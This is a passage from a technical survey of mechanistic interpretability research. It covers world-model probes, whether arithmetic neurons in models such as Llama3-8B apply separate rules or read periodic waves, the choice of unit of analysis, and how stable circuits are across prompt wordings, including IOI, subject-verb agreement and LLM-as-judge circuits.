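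They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The last column of the table shows the share of routes that were still valid when each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Shortest on altered maps | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
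| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| *True map* | *1.00* | *1.00* | *100%* |

When Vafa's team tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's directions, they got streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. They got a much more accurate drawing from the true map's directions with random mistakes added at the same rate, so random mistakes alone don't explain the result. But the random-walk model still handled detours far better than the others, which suggests that what a network learns depends heavily on how varied its training data is.

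Language models showed a similar gap on puzzles about who sits where among three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction. The low compression score means that it often judged the same new statement differently after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. These results are for models from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

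*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) extends this approach to planetary motion. Its *inductive bias probe* tests how a trained model extrapolates from a small amount of information. If the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, its extrapolations should reflect the forces between bodies. The model predicted orbits accurately, but the formula the researchers fitted to its force predictions was a nonsensical law. Models that did better on such probes also did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depend on the same underlying world.

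*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the forces didn't emerge even in a GPT-2-sized transformer trained on 20 billion tokens, and the reason remained unclear. The paper contrasts Kepler's geometric description of orbits with Newton's account of what causes them. The failure is limited evidence for heuristics, because a network with no concept of force could still use one compact procedure, such as fitting an ellipse to every orbit.

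### General mechanisms in pretrained models

Pretrained models do contain parts that work across many contexts. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in different languages. When Anthropic's researchers fixed the feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model claimed to be the bridge. This is good evidence that the model has a general representation that affects what it writes, but it doesn't show that the model uses a general procedure.

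Induction heads are closer to a clean algorithm, because they apply the same copying operation to any repeated text. Factual recall also follows a common route. Earlier work, which Chughtai and colleagues build on, found that MLP layers gather facts about the subject, information about the relation moves to the final position, and attention heads in later layers extract the answer. Some heads help answer several kinds of question. One extracts a country's currency and cities as well as its name, and another promotes both sports and countries, depending on the relation.

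These examples make it unlikely that everything in a language model is a rule for one narrow case, but they don't show that a model relies on a general mechanism alone. The route for factual recall, for instance, ends in several mechanisms whose effects add together.

### When local rules are enough

Othello allows the most direct comparison between internal and behavioural evidence. Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on two of Li's networks. The one trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, and played almost entirely legally even with detours. The 2024 analysis described this kind of network as a bag of heuristics. The other network, trained on about 110,000 championship games, did badly on both tests and failed as soon as the researchers introduced detours. Yet probes could read the board from this network with an error rate of 9.4% at the best layer.

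A collection of local rules can therefore produce consistent behaviour, while a model with a readable internal board may still behave inconsistently. Behavioural tests can reveal failures that nobody would have thought to look for inside the network, and they work on models whose weights are private. But they can't distinguish one general rule from many detectors that give the same answers. When a model fails, they also can't show whether it used a collection of local rules or a single incorrect procedure. Answering those questions requires intervening on the network's parts.

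Othello suits local rules better than arithmetic does, because its board has a fixed size and a finite list of patterns can cover every legal move. A fixed set of narrow rules is unlikely to cover all sums, since numbers have no upper limit. But the sums researchers have tested use operands below 300, and a large enough set of overlapping rules could in principle get all of those right. Accuracy in that range therefore can't show whether a model has learned a method that would work for larger numbers.

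## Whether heuristic neurons are an artefact of the unit chosen

Nikankin and colleagues studied neurons one at a time, a method open to a general objection. If a single procedure is spread over many neurons, a researcher who plots each neuron separately will see many narrow, overlapping patterns and may describe each one as a rule, even though one formula generates them all. The bag of heuristics would then be an artefact of the *unit of analysis*, the kind of part the researcher divided the model into.

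Heuristic neurons can be an artefact of the unit chosen. The neurons that McCracken's team studied in modular addition, for example, look like separate detectors until someone groups them by frequency. But a real collection of unrelated rules would also produce narrow, overlapping patterns. To decide between the two descriptions, researchers need a case where the descriptions make different predictions.

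### Two neurons that read waves

Let s be the sum of the two numbers in the prompt. Suppose that the model represents s partly as a wave with a period of 10, as in the helix account, and that one neuron computes

activation = ReLU(cos(2π(s − 8)/10) − 0.9)

where ReLU turns negative values into zero. The table shows the result for each last digit of s.

| Last digit of s | 8 | 7 or 9 | 6 or 0 | 5 or 1 | 4 or 2 | 3 |
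|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |
| Wave minus 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.09 | −0.59 | −1.21 | −1.71 | −1.90 |
| Activation | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron fires only when the sum ends in 8, so a researcher would accurately label it as a remainder rule. (Nikankin's team would list it under digit patterns, because they treat remainders on division by 10 as a special case of those.) Nine more neurons could read the same circle and peak at the other digits. The ten would look like ten rules, although one formula describes them all, with a single number that changes from neuron to neuron.

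Now take a neuron that reads a wave with a period of 100, centred on 65:

activation = ReLU(cos(2π(s − 65)/100) − 0.55)

It fires when s is between 50 and 80. It also fires between 150 and 180, between 250 and 280, and so on, because the wave repeats. A true range rule would fire in only one of these intervals.

The range of numbers that researchers test therefore affects how a neuron is classified. If a neuron reads this wave for a single operand and the operands stop at 99, it fires in one interval and looks exactly like a range rule. Nikankin's team used operands up to 300, and their matching procedure would not mistake the neuron for a range rule over that range. If its output vector favours all the intervals equally, fewer than a fifth of its strongest responses fall between 150 and 180, and the threshold for a label is 60%. The procedure would instead label it with the rule "the tens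 digit is 6", which at least 90% of its strongest responses would fit.

One neuron in the last layer of Llama3-8B has the label "the tens digit is 6", and the numbers it promotes most include 63, 163, 263, 363 and 663, which fits a wave with a period of 100. Another neuron in that layer has labels that include the range 240–270, and the ten numbers it promotes most are 250 to 259. A single wave with a period of 100 can't explain this second neuron, because the wave would promote the 150s and 350s just as much.

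### A test for waves

The four periods in the helix account (2, 5, 10 and 100) all divide 100. Anything a neuron computes from these waves alone therefore repeats every 100, however it combines them. The helix also has a straight-line part, which adds a fixed amount per step of 100. So if an ordinary neuron gets its input only from the helix, raising the first operand by 100 should change that input by about the same amount on every prompt. For a rule such as "the sum is between 150 and 180", the change should depend on the starting point. Raising the sum from 65 to 165 switches the rule on, raising it from 165 to 265 switches it off, and raising it from 200 to 300 leaves it off.

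Researchers would have to look at the neuron's input before the threshold, since ReLU outputs zero for everything below it. Looking at this input also helps with last digits. In the table, sums that end in 7 or 9 come closest to activating the neuron, and sums that end in 3 are furthest away. We would not expect a separate detector for the digit 8 to produce that order.

GPT-J is a poor model for the 100-step test because its number representation changes abruptly at 100. Llama3-8B is more suitable, but each of its neurons multiplies two signals, so researchers would have to test the signals separately.

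The test can't rule out waves in general. A wave with a period of 1,000, centred on 165, fires in only one interval among the numbers for which Llama 3 has single tokens, so it would be indistinguishable from a range rule. Enough waves can also reproduce any firing pattern. A failed test would count against a description with a few fixed waves, and anyone proposing a description with many waves would have to justify its length.

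The helix's four waves don't seem to explain one published example. A neuron that Nikankin's team found important for subtraction has the label "the result is divisible by 8", and the ten numbers it promotes most are all multiples of 16, including 96, 192 and 288. Any combination of the four waves has the same value at 96 and 196, but 196 isn't a multiple of 8. Either Llama3-8B uses other waves too, or some of its neurons follow rules with a different origin.

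### Neurons as the unit

Many researchers gave up on single neurons because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this was premature. Earlier comparisons had often used the entries of an MLP layer's output vector instead of the activations of its neurons. The paper compares the two in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. With a better method for estimating each neuron's contribution, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, so these circuits were about as small as those built from learned features.

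A small circuit doesn't show that each neuron in it has a separate job, since 200 neurons could share one procedure. The paper's appendix on addition is more informative. Arora's team gave the instruction-tuned version of the same model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each neuron, they measured how well its estimated contribution to the output separates one kind of sum, such as those ending in 7, from all others. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The best neuron for each last digit scored between 0.94 and 0.999.

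They then repeated the search for remainders on division by 2 to 9. They found one strong neuron for division by 2 and one for division by 5, but for 3, 7 and 9, every neuron scored between 0.4 and 0.6. This is expected if the rules come from decimal waves, and it casts doubt on Nikankin's labels for remainders on division by numbers such as 7. The two studies aren't fully comparable, though, because Nikankin's labels also cover remainders of the operands, larger numbers and other operations.

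Seven neurons in the published list of last-digit neurons appear under two digits, and in all seven cases the digits are neighbours, such as 0 and 1 or 6 and 7. If the pairs were random, only two in nine would be neighbours. This suggests that the neurons respond to something that varies gradually from one digit to the next, such as a position on a circle, since independent rules for each digit would not favour neighbours. But four of the seven have activations of opposite sign for the two digits, so their response must be more complicated than a single slow wave across the digits.

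The neurons for the tens digit are noisier, and Arora and colleagues think they may be estimating the size of the sum. One neuron in layer 19 favours sums with a tens digit of 2 or 7. A wave with a period of 50 would explain this, but a single range or a single digit would not. The helix doesn't include that period, but a neuron can produce it by multiplying two waves with a period of 100.

One advantage of neurons is that researchers don't need to train anything to find them. The main risk, raised in the original objection, is that a mechanism spread over many neurons looks fragmented. Labels can also mislead. An automatic system described a neuron for sums ending in 7 as a detector for years ending in 7 in texts about US presidents and historical timelines. The circuits are often still too large for a person to read, so Arora's team call for better ways to group the neurons.

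### Learned features as the unit

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Anthropic's researchers used a transcoder, which applies the same idea to MLP layers, to trace how a model adds 36 and 59. Their trace is the best evidence on arithmetic from learned features.

These features introduce artefacts of their own. They only approximate the original activations, so part of the computation ends up in error terms that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues also mention *splitting*, in which one general feature breaks into several narrow ones, and *absorption*, in which a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature should cover.

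Splitting can make a circular representation of the last digit look like a set of rules. A point on a circle needs two coordinates, and usually neither is zero. A method that rewards having few active features can do better with ten features, one for each last digit, because only one has to be active at a time. So when a transcoder has separate features for "ends in 5" and "ends in 6", that is weak evidence that the model itself treats them separately.

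Still, analyses of neurons and of features sometimes find the same groups. Arora's team traced how their Llama model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked out 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched those that Anthropic's researchers had found with transcoder features in a different model. Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the model's top answer in ways that fitted their supposed roles, but changing the "state" group didn't alter it. The comparison covers only one prompt, and the researchers knew which groups to look for.

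### Subspaces as the unit

A *subspace* is a set of directions in a model's activations, and it can involve any number of neurons. Researchers commonly find one in two ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose a shape, the helix, and fitted it to the model's activations for each number. Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and use gradient descent to look for subspaces that behave like its intermediate values. If the algorithm has a variable for the last digit, for example, replacing the contents of the matching subspace with those from another sum should change the last digit of the answer.

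Subspaces have produced the most compact description of numbers so far, since the helix uses only nine values per number. They can also show a procedure spread over many neurons, as the objection requires. But the researcher has to supply the shape or algorithm, and a good match doesn't rule out others.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show how serious this problem can be. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then tested two algorithms for XOR. One checks for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and accepts either. The other checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Both algorithms passed the test perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways. Starting from circuits didn't settle the interpretation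 either, because 85 circuits computed XOR without error and each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once. Language models learn many tasks, so the problem could be less severe for them. But nobody can list every possible explanation for a large model, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale needs to show why.

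Changing a subspace can also activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, which could make a wrong explanation look right. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over this in which one side replied that the explanations still predict and control the model's behaviour. That defence is reasonable if the goal is control, but less convincing if the goal is to find out which algorithm the model uses.

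The Fourier analysis behind the helix has a more specific weakness. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a wave with a period of 2 when they analysed GPT-J's activations for the 360 numbers from 0 to 359, but it disappeared when they added one more number. They kept the wave because later experiments showed that it affects the model's answers.

### Parameter components as the unit

Neurons, features and subspaces all describe a model's activations, but a newer group of methods divides up its *parameters*, the learned weights used to compute those activations. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the resulting *parameter components* should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

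*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) derives its version of these requirements from description length, the number of bits needed to specify the components that the model uses on an input. Its method has a setting that controls how finely it divides the model. At one extreme, all the components merge into the original network. The number of mechanisms that researchers find therefore depends partly on this setting.

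Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this approach to an entire small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided each weight matrix into pieces that read from one direction in the activations and write to another. If the method marks a set of pieces as unnecessary for an input, researchers should be able to remove any selection of them without changing the output. During training, the method searches for the selection whose removal would change the output most. Bushnaq and colleagues report that their pieces were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features and showed less splitting.

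Decomposing a model's parameters into components could in principle test the objection directly. If the model adds by one procedure spread over many neurons, a good decomposition should yield a few components that are used on every sum. If it uses a bag of rules, the decomposition should yield many components, each needed only for some sums. But the paper's main case studies are about pronouns and closing brackets, so they provide no evidence on arithmetic.

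The method could also split a single mechanism into pieces. A circle spans two directions, and each piece reads from only one, so a rotation would need at least two pieces. Researchers would then have to recognise that the pieces belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure for grouping them but seldom used it.

### Replies in favour of the heuristic reading

One reply is that neurons aren't an arbitrary choice of unit. In an MLP layer, the non-linear step acts on each neuron separately, and without that step the layer couldn't sharply distinguish one sum from another. The neuron for sums that end in 8 takes a wave as input but passes on a signal only when the last digit is 8, so later layers can't use its output to distinguish a sum ending in 3 from one ending in 7. The neuron therefore applies a last-digit rule, even if its input is a wave.

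This is a good defence of the labels, but it doesn't show that the rules are independent of one another, which depends on where their inputs come from and what happens to their outputs. If the output vectors of the ten last-digit neurons also lie on a circle, their sum is another wave and the rules are just an intermediate step. The evidence from GPT-J is mixed. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that neurons usually promote numbers with the same period as their input wave, but that simple trigonometric functions don't fit the promoted numbers well.

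Another reply cites knockouts, where removing the neurons for a given rule mainly hurt the sums that fit the rule, but wave-shaped responses would produce the same result. If ten neurons read one circle, removing those that peak at 8 will mostly damage sums that end in 8. Steering experiments are more useful because they can show whether distance on the circle matters. When Du's team tried to change the last digit of an answer, changing 0 to its neighbour 9 worked far more often than changing 0 to 4, which is nearly opposite. This favours a circle, although it is only one comparison.

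A third reply is that periodic waves don't fully explain the model's mistakes. They explain why GPT-J's wrong answers tend to be off by exactly 10, but because they are symmetrical, they predict as many answers 10 too high as 10 too low, and the low answers are much more common. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute this to a general bias toward smaller numbers in the model's logits. This is plausible and also fits the model's difficulties with larger operands, but it adds something other than a wave to the account.

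The objection is strongest for last digits. The neighbouring pairs and the near-absence of remainders unrelated to 10 suggest that these neurons have a common source in Llama. The objection is weaker for ranges, because some of them don't repeat as the helix's waves would.

### Criteria for choosing a description

Four criteria would help researchers choose between rules and waves, or between any two descriptions in different units.

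A shorter description is better if it predicts the model's behaviour equally well. This condition matters because a rule label is very short but doesn't specify how strongly a neuron fires. Kantamneni and Tegmark's neuron formulas do, but together they need about 124,000 fitted numbers, so the shared periods make the description look simpler than it is. If researchers could replace most of these numbers with a few shared ones, as in the example of the ten last-digit neurons, the case for a single procedure would be much stronger. But length alone can't determine which explanation is right. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra part is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not identify a single best one.

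Descriptions that agree on the right answer can differ in which wrong answers they make likely. The helix's waves, for example, favour answers that are off by 10. Researchers could get a similar prediction from a bag of rules by adding up the rules' contributions to every candidate answer and seeing which wrong answer gets the most support. Nikankin's team measured only the support for the right answer, which doesn't predict which wrong answer the model will give when it fails.

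Researchers could compare range rules with periodic waves by fitting both to operands below 200 and using them to predict how each neuron responds between 200 and 300. A range rule predicts that a neuron for 50–80 doesn't fire there, while a wave with a period of 100 predicts that it fires again at 250–280. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a less demanding version of this test on GPT-J's number representations. They fitted a helix to the numbers from 0 to 99, leaving out those ending in 3, and the helix roughly predicted where the omitted numbers fell. This shows that the curve is smooth between known points, but not that it continues beyond them.

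The most demanding test of a description is to replace the neurons' real values with the values it predicts, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with their wave formulas. To test the rule labels for Llama3-8B this way, researchers would first need to extend them to predict how strongly each neuron should fire. Researchers should also choose interventions for which the descriptions predict different results. For example, they could shift the peak of a model's internal wave for the sum from 8 to halfway between 8 and 9. The neurons for 8 and 9 should then respond equally if they depend on the wave, but change little if they respond to a separate signal for each digit.

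## Comparing the circuits found under different prompt wordings

The arithmetic studies mostly use sums written in one fixed format. Other studies keep the task the same, change the prompt, and check whether the same heads and connections still perform it. These studies mostly use small models and simple language tasks, most often indirect object identification (IOI).

### Prompts that the IOI algorithm shouldn't solve

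The three-step IOI algorithm gives no answer when both names occur twice, but Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small usually still picks the right name. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the original circuit and the full model on two variants in which both names repeat. The first adds "Mary was happy" to the middle of the prompt. The second also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times. A circuit that dropped the most frequent name would wrongly answer "John" on the second variant.

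The table shows the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" on 200 prompts of each kind. The last column is for new circuits the researchers found for the variants.

| Times "Mary" occurs | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model did worse on the variants but still favoured "Mary". The original circuit did much better than the model, with a logit difference 2.6 times the model's when "Mary" appeared three times. Although the circuit gives the right answer, this mismatch is a failure because a circuit is supposed to reproduce what the model does.

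This happened because Nainani and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit. In ordinary IOI prompts only "John" is repeated, so the original circuit includes the connections that carry information from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but no such connections from a second "Mary". When they ran the circuit on the variants, the ablation removed the signal that "Mary" was repeated too. With only the signal for "John" left, the circuit suppressed "John" and got the answer right. They call this *S2 hacking*, after their label for the second "John".

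The full model lacks this help. One of its S-inhibition heads, head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". Inside the isolated circuit, the same head attends more than twice as much to "John". Two S-inhibition heads in layer 7 attend much more to "John" than to "Mary" even in the full model, which may be why the model still tends to answer "Mary".

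To find out how the full model handles the variants, the researchers put back connections from the repeated "Mary". Ten extra connections were enough to bring the circuit to 77% of the model's logit difference with two Marys, and 20 were enough to reach 79% with three. The original circuit's 110 connections make up 92% of the first new circuit and 85% of the second. All three circuits have the same 26 heads.

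Some of this agreement was guaranteed, because the procedure built the new circuits by adding to the original one. But the team also measured the effect of every head in the model, and none outside the original circuit had a large enough effect to be included in the new ones. The variants only insert a sentence or two, so they are a mild test of rewording.

So the heads stay the same, but "drop the name that occurs twice" no longer describes what they do. In the variants they pass on signals against both names, and the answer depends on which signal is stronger. Both the model and the new circuit for two Marys did better when "Mary" came before "John". Nainani and colleagues suspect this is because head 2.2 mostly attends to whichever name comes first. They left the details of how the model chooses between two repeated names to later work.

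### A separate circuit for each prompt

The order of the names also matters in ordinary IOI prompts, according to Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method, ACC++, finds a circuit for a single prompt from one run of the model, without any patching. It works backwards from the heads that directly raise the logit of the right answer:

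1. A head decides how much attention to pay to an earlier word by comparing the residual streams at two positions along a limited set of directions (64 in GPT-2 small). ACC++ calculates how much each earlier component contributes to this comparison along each direction.
2. It removes the largest contributions one at a time until the head's attention to that word falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the *signals* that made the head attend there.
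3. It repeats the analysis for the attention heads that sent those signals.

The method explains why heads attend where they do, but not what caused an MLP layer to produce a signal. It also selects signals by their effect on attention, not on the answer, although ablating them often affected IOI performance too.

Franco and colleagues created 3,000 prompts from 15 wordings and two name orders. The indirect object comes first in one order ("Mary and John went to the store, John gave") and second in the other ("John and Mary went to the store, John gave"). The researchers traced the prompts that each model answered correctly, counted the signals each pair of circuits shared, and grouped the most similar circuits together.

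The circuits grouped differently in each model. In GPT-2 small, they split cleanly into two groups, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording and showed little grouping by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, they tended to separate by name order, but the boundary was blurred, and several groups mixed name orders and wordings. The effect of changing an IOI prompt's wording or name order on the circuit therefore depends on the model.

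In GPT-2 small, name mover head 9.9 copies the answer in both groups, but very different signals direct its attention. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers describe as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because of that mark. This can't work when the indirect object is the first of the two names, so head 9.9 then relies on more general signals, such as one for words that repeat or mirror something earlier in the sentence.

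This looks like two procedures for one task, but that reading relies on descriptions of the signals, which may be wrong. A language model wrote the descriptions, and a separate automatic test checked whether they could distinguish text that strongly activates a signal from random text. The descriptions passed for only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, and Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. The evidence that head 9.9 receives different signals doesn't depend on the descriptions, because it comes from comparing the signals directly.

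Wordings in different groups can still rely on similar mechanisms. In Pythia-160M, the researchers compared a typical circuit for people "working at" a place with one for people "commuting to" it. These wordings belong to different groups, yet mostly the same heads received matching signals, though the signals were attached to different words. In GPT-2 small, head 3.2 in one group receives almost the same signal as head 4.7 in the other, so different heads may do similar work.

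Translation rewords a prompt more drastically. Franco and colleagues traced the circuits that mGPT, a multilingual model, uses on IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. They shared many components across languages, but the signals were often language-specific. Circuits differed more between less closely related languages, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and genetic distance (how far apart the languages are in the family tree). This result is tentative because four languages make only six pairs.

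### Subject–verb agreement in different sentences

Wu and colleagues also found a circuit for each prompt, but they ranked connections by their effect on the model's output. They tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on IOI, subject–verb agreement and *greater-than*, where the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1341 to the year 13" with a number above 41. For each task, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and calculated the overlap between every pair of circuits. They generally made the circuits large enough that faithfulness was, on average, less than 0.2 away from a perfect score of 1.

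The templates split most clearly for agreement in GPT-2 small, where they fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one complete circuit for a task, because there are unlimited ways to express it.

Although a task can be worded in an unlimited number of ways, a few circuits might cover a great many of them. The agreement prompts used 15 sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version, and these produced only two main groups.

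These patterns also differ in which noun the verb has to agree with. It is the first noun in "The farmer from the villages" and the last noun in "The farmers that the villager", where it is also the last word of the prompt. In the second prompt, the model therefore has the information it needs at the position where it makes its prediction, while in the first, attention heads have to bring it from an earlier word. Any model would probably need partly different components for the two prompts, whatever procedure it used. This difference may not be what separates the two groups, but it makes low overlap on this task weaker evidence that the model has several procedures for the same job.

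The same difference appears in the researchers' example of a circuit that backfires. They took a circuit from the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" and used it on "The teachers the parent". They scored it by subtracting the probability of the wrong verb forms from the probability of the right ones.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
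| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

With the circuit found on the senators prompt, the model preferred the wrong verb form on the teachers prompt. Wu and colleagues warn that steering a model with a circuit found on some wordings could therefore have the opposite effect on others.

The negative score may only mean that the senators circuit had little effect. The test keeps every connection outside the circuit at its value from a corrupted prompt, here "The teachers the parents", which calls for the opposite verb form. A circuit that did nothing would therefore leave the model with its preference on the corrupted prompt, which is normally for the wrong form. The researchers don't give the score for the corrupted prompt, so it isn't clear whether the senators circuit pushed the model towards the wrong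 form or just failed to push it towards the right one. The teachers circuit worked fairly well on the senators prompt, and this is only one pair of prompts.

Differences between the single-prompt IOI circuits in GPT-2 small are harder to interpret, because the circuits leave out a good deal of what the model does. Even with 6,000 connections, about 20% of the model's total, they didn't reach the target for faithfulness.

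### How much circuits vary when the wording stays the same

A difference between the circuits found under two wordings means little unless researchers know how much circuits vary anyway. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the same three tasks. They used the *bootstrap*, a standard statistical method, to make 100 new datasets, each the same size as the original. They filled each one by drawing prompts at random from the original, allowing repeats, and then searched for the circuit again. They also tried paraphrased prompts and fresh datasets of the same kind.

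| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 44% |
| Fresh datasets | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the original prompts did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts, so the paraphrasing average covers fewer tasks. Each bootstrap dataset also contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them repeated, which makes it a less reliable sample. Still, a researcher who found an overlap of 0.56 between the circuits for two wordings couldn't assume that the wording caused the difference.

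The circuits found are unstable partly because a connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its average effect. When they used a common fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

Another reason is that some of the circuits were tiny. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the method found circuits of between 3 and 33 connections, depending on the task and settings. If two circuits have seven connections each and differ in two of them, they share five of nine distinct connections, an overlap of only 0.56. Many of these circuits also explained the model poorly. On IOI, they disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so it isn't surprising that they changed easily.

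Search settings can affect which circuit is found even more than the data does. On the greater-than task, the researchers changed how the method averages scores across prompts and what it substitutes for a connection's activation. The two circuits had errors of 19% and 20%, but their overlap was only 0.09. Comparing wordings is therefore informative only if researchers use the same method and settings for both. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets.

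### A more stable way to score connections

Some of this variation comes from the scoring method, which researchers can improve. *EAP-IG*, the method that Méloux's team mainly used, changes the input from a corrupted prompt to a clean one in K small steps. Let aₖ be a connection's activation after k steps, and let gₖ be how strongly the output responds to a small change in that activation. The score is then

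EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) × (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1}) / K

This gives every step the same weight, even if the activation hardly changes during some steps and changes a lot during others. Wu and colleagues propose a method called *CEAP*, which multiplies each response by the change that actually takes place in that step:

CEAP: g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

The following example is a three-step version of one they use to prove that the difference matters. Each step shows the change in activation multiplied by the response.

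| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection A | ⅓ × 1 | 1 × 0 | ⅓ × 1 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| Connection B | 1 × ⅓ | 1 × ⅓ | 1 × ⅓ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Connection A changes most in step 2, when it doesn't affect the output. EAP-IG doesn't account for this and ranks A above B, although B has the larger effect, so a search that kept only one of them would keep A.

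Wu and colleagues compared CEAP and EAP-IG on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped, treating each template separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but they weren't consistently more faithful. Better scoring can therefore make circuits vary less between prompt samples without necessarily explaining the model better.

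Resampling variance is unlikely to explain the groups of circuits that Wu's and Franco's teams found. Both teams traced each prompt separately, so comparing prompts within a group shows how much circuits vary when the relevant feature of the prompt stays the same. In GPT-2 small, the agreement circuits varied far less within each group than between the two groups, and the IOI circuits divided cleanly by name order.

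### Rewording instructions for models that grade text

Some circuits hardly change when researchers reword the prompt. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied five open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Developers often use language models as *judges* that grade other models' answers. The five models gave ratings from 1 to 5 on five tasks, including how grammatical a sentence is and how similar two sentences are. The researchers found the circuits by comparing prompts that deserve a high rating with matching prompts that deserve a low one.

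They then paraphrased the instructions and repeated the search. The new circuits overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data did with each other. Only renaming the field labels, which mark the different parts of the prompt, noticeably reduced the overlap. The heads may use these labels to locate the text they need, which would explain why renaming them matters more than rewording the instructions.

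Asking for a different kind of answer also changed the circuits. Feldhus and colleagues compared ratings with yes-or-no answers and found that the two circuits share a core but have separate parts that turn the judgement into the requested answer. For grammaticality in Gemma-3-12B, three of the 17 heads they analysed served both formats, nine only ratings, and five only yes-or-no answers. The formats can also lead to conflicting judgements. The same model rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

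Several things could explain why these circuits are less sensitive to wording than those in GPT-2 small. Paraphrasing an instruction leaves the text to be judged and the possible answers unchanged, while the agreement templates change the grammar of the sentence. The models are also much larger and were trained to follow instructions. Feldhus's team combined the scores from at least 100 pairs of prompts for each circuit, which could hide differences that tracing each prompt separately would reveal. Researchers would need to use the same method on both kinds of task to separate these explanations.

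Comparing with resampling is also a weaker test when resampling itself changes the circuit a lot, because a paraphrase can then change the circuit just as much and still pass. Feldhus and colleagues found that in the larger models, the most important connections varied between parts of the data, although the components stayed largely the same.

### What overlap scores can't show

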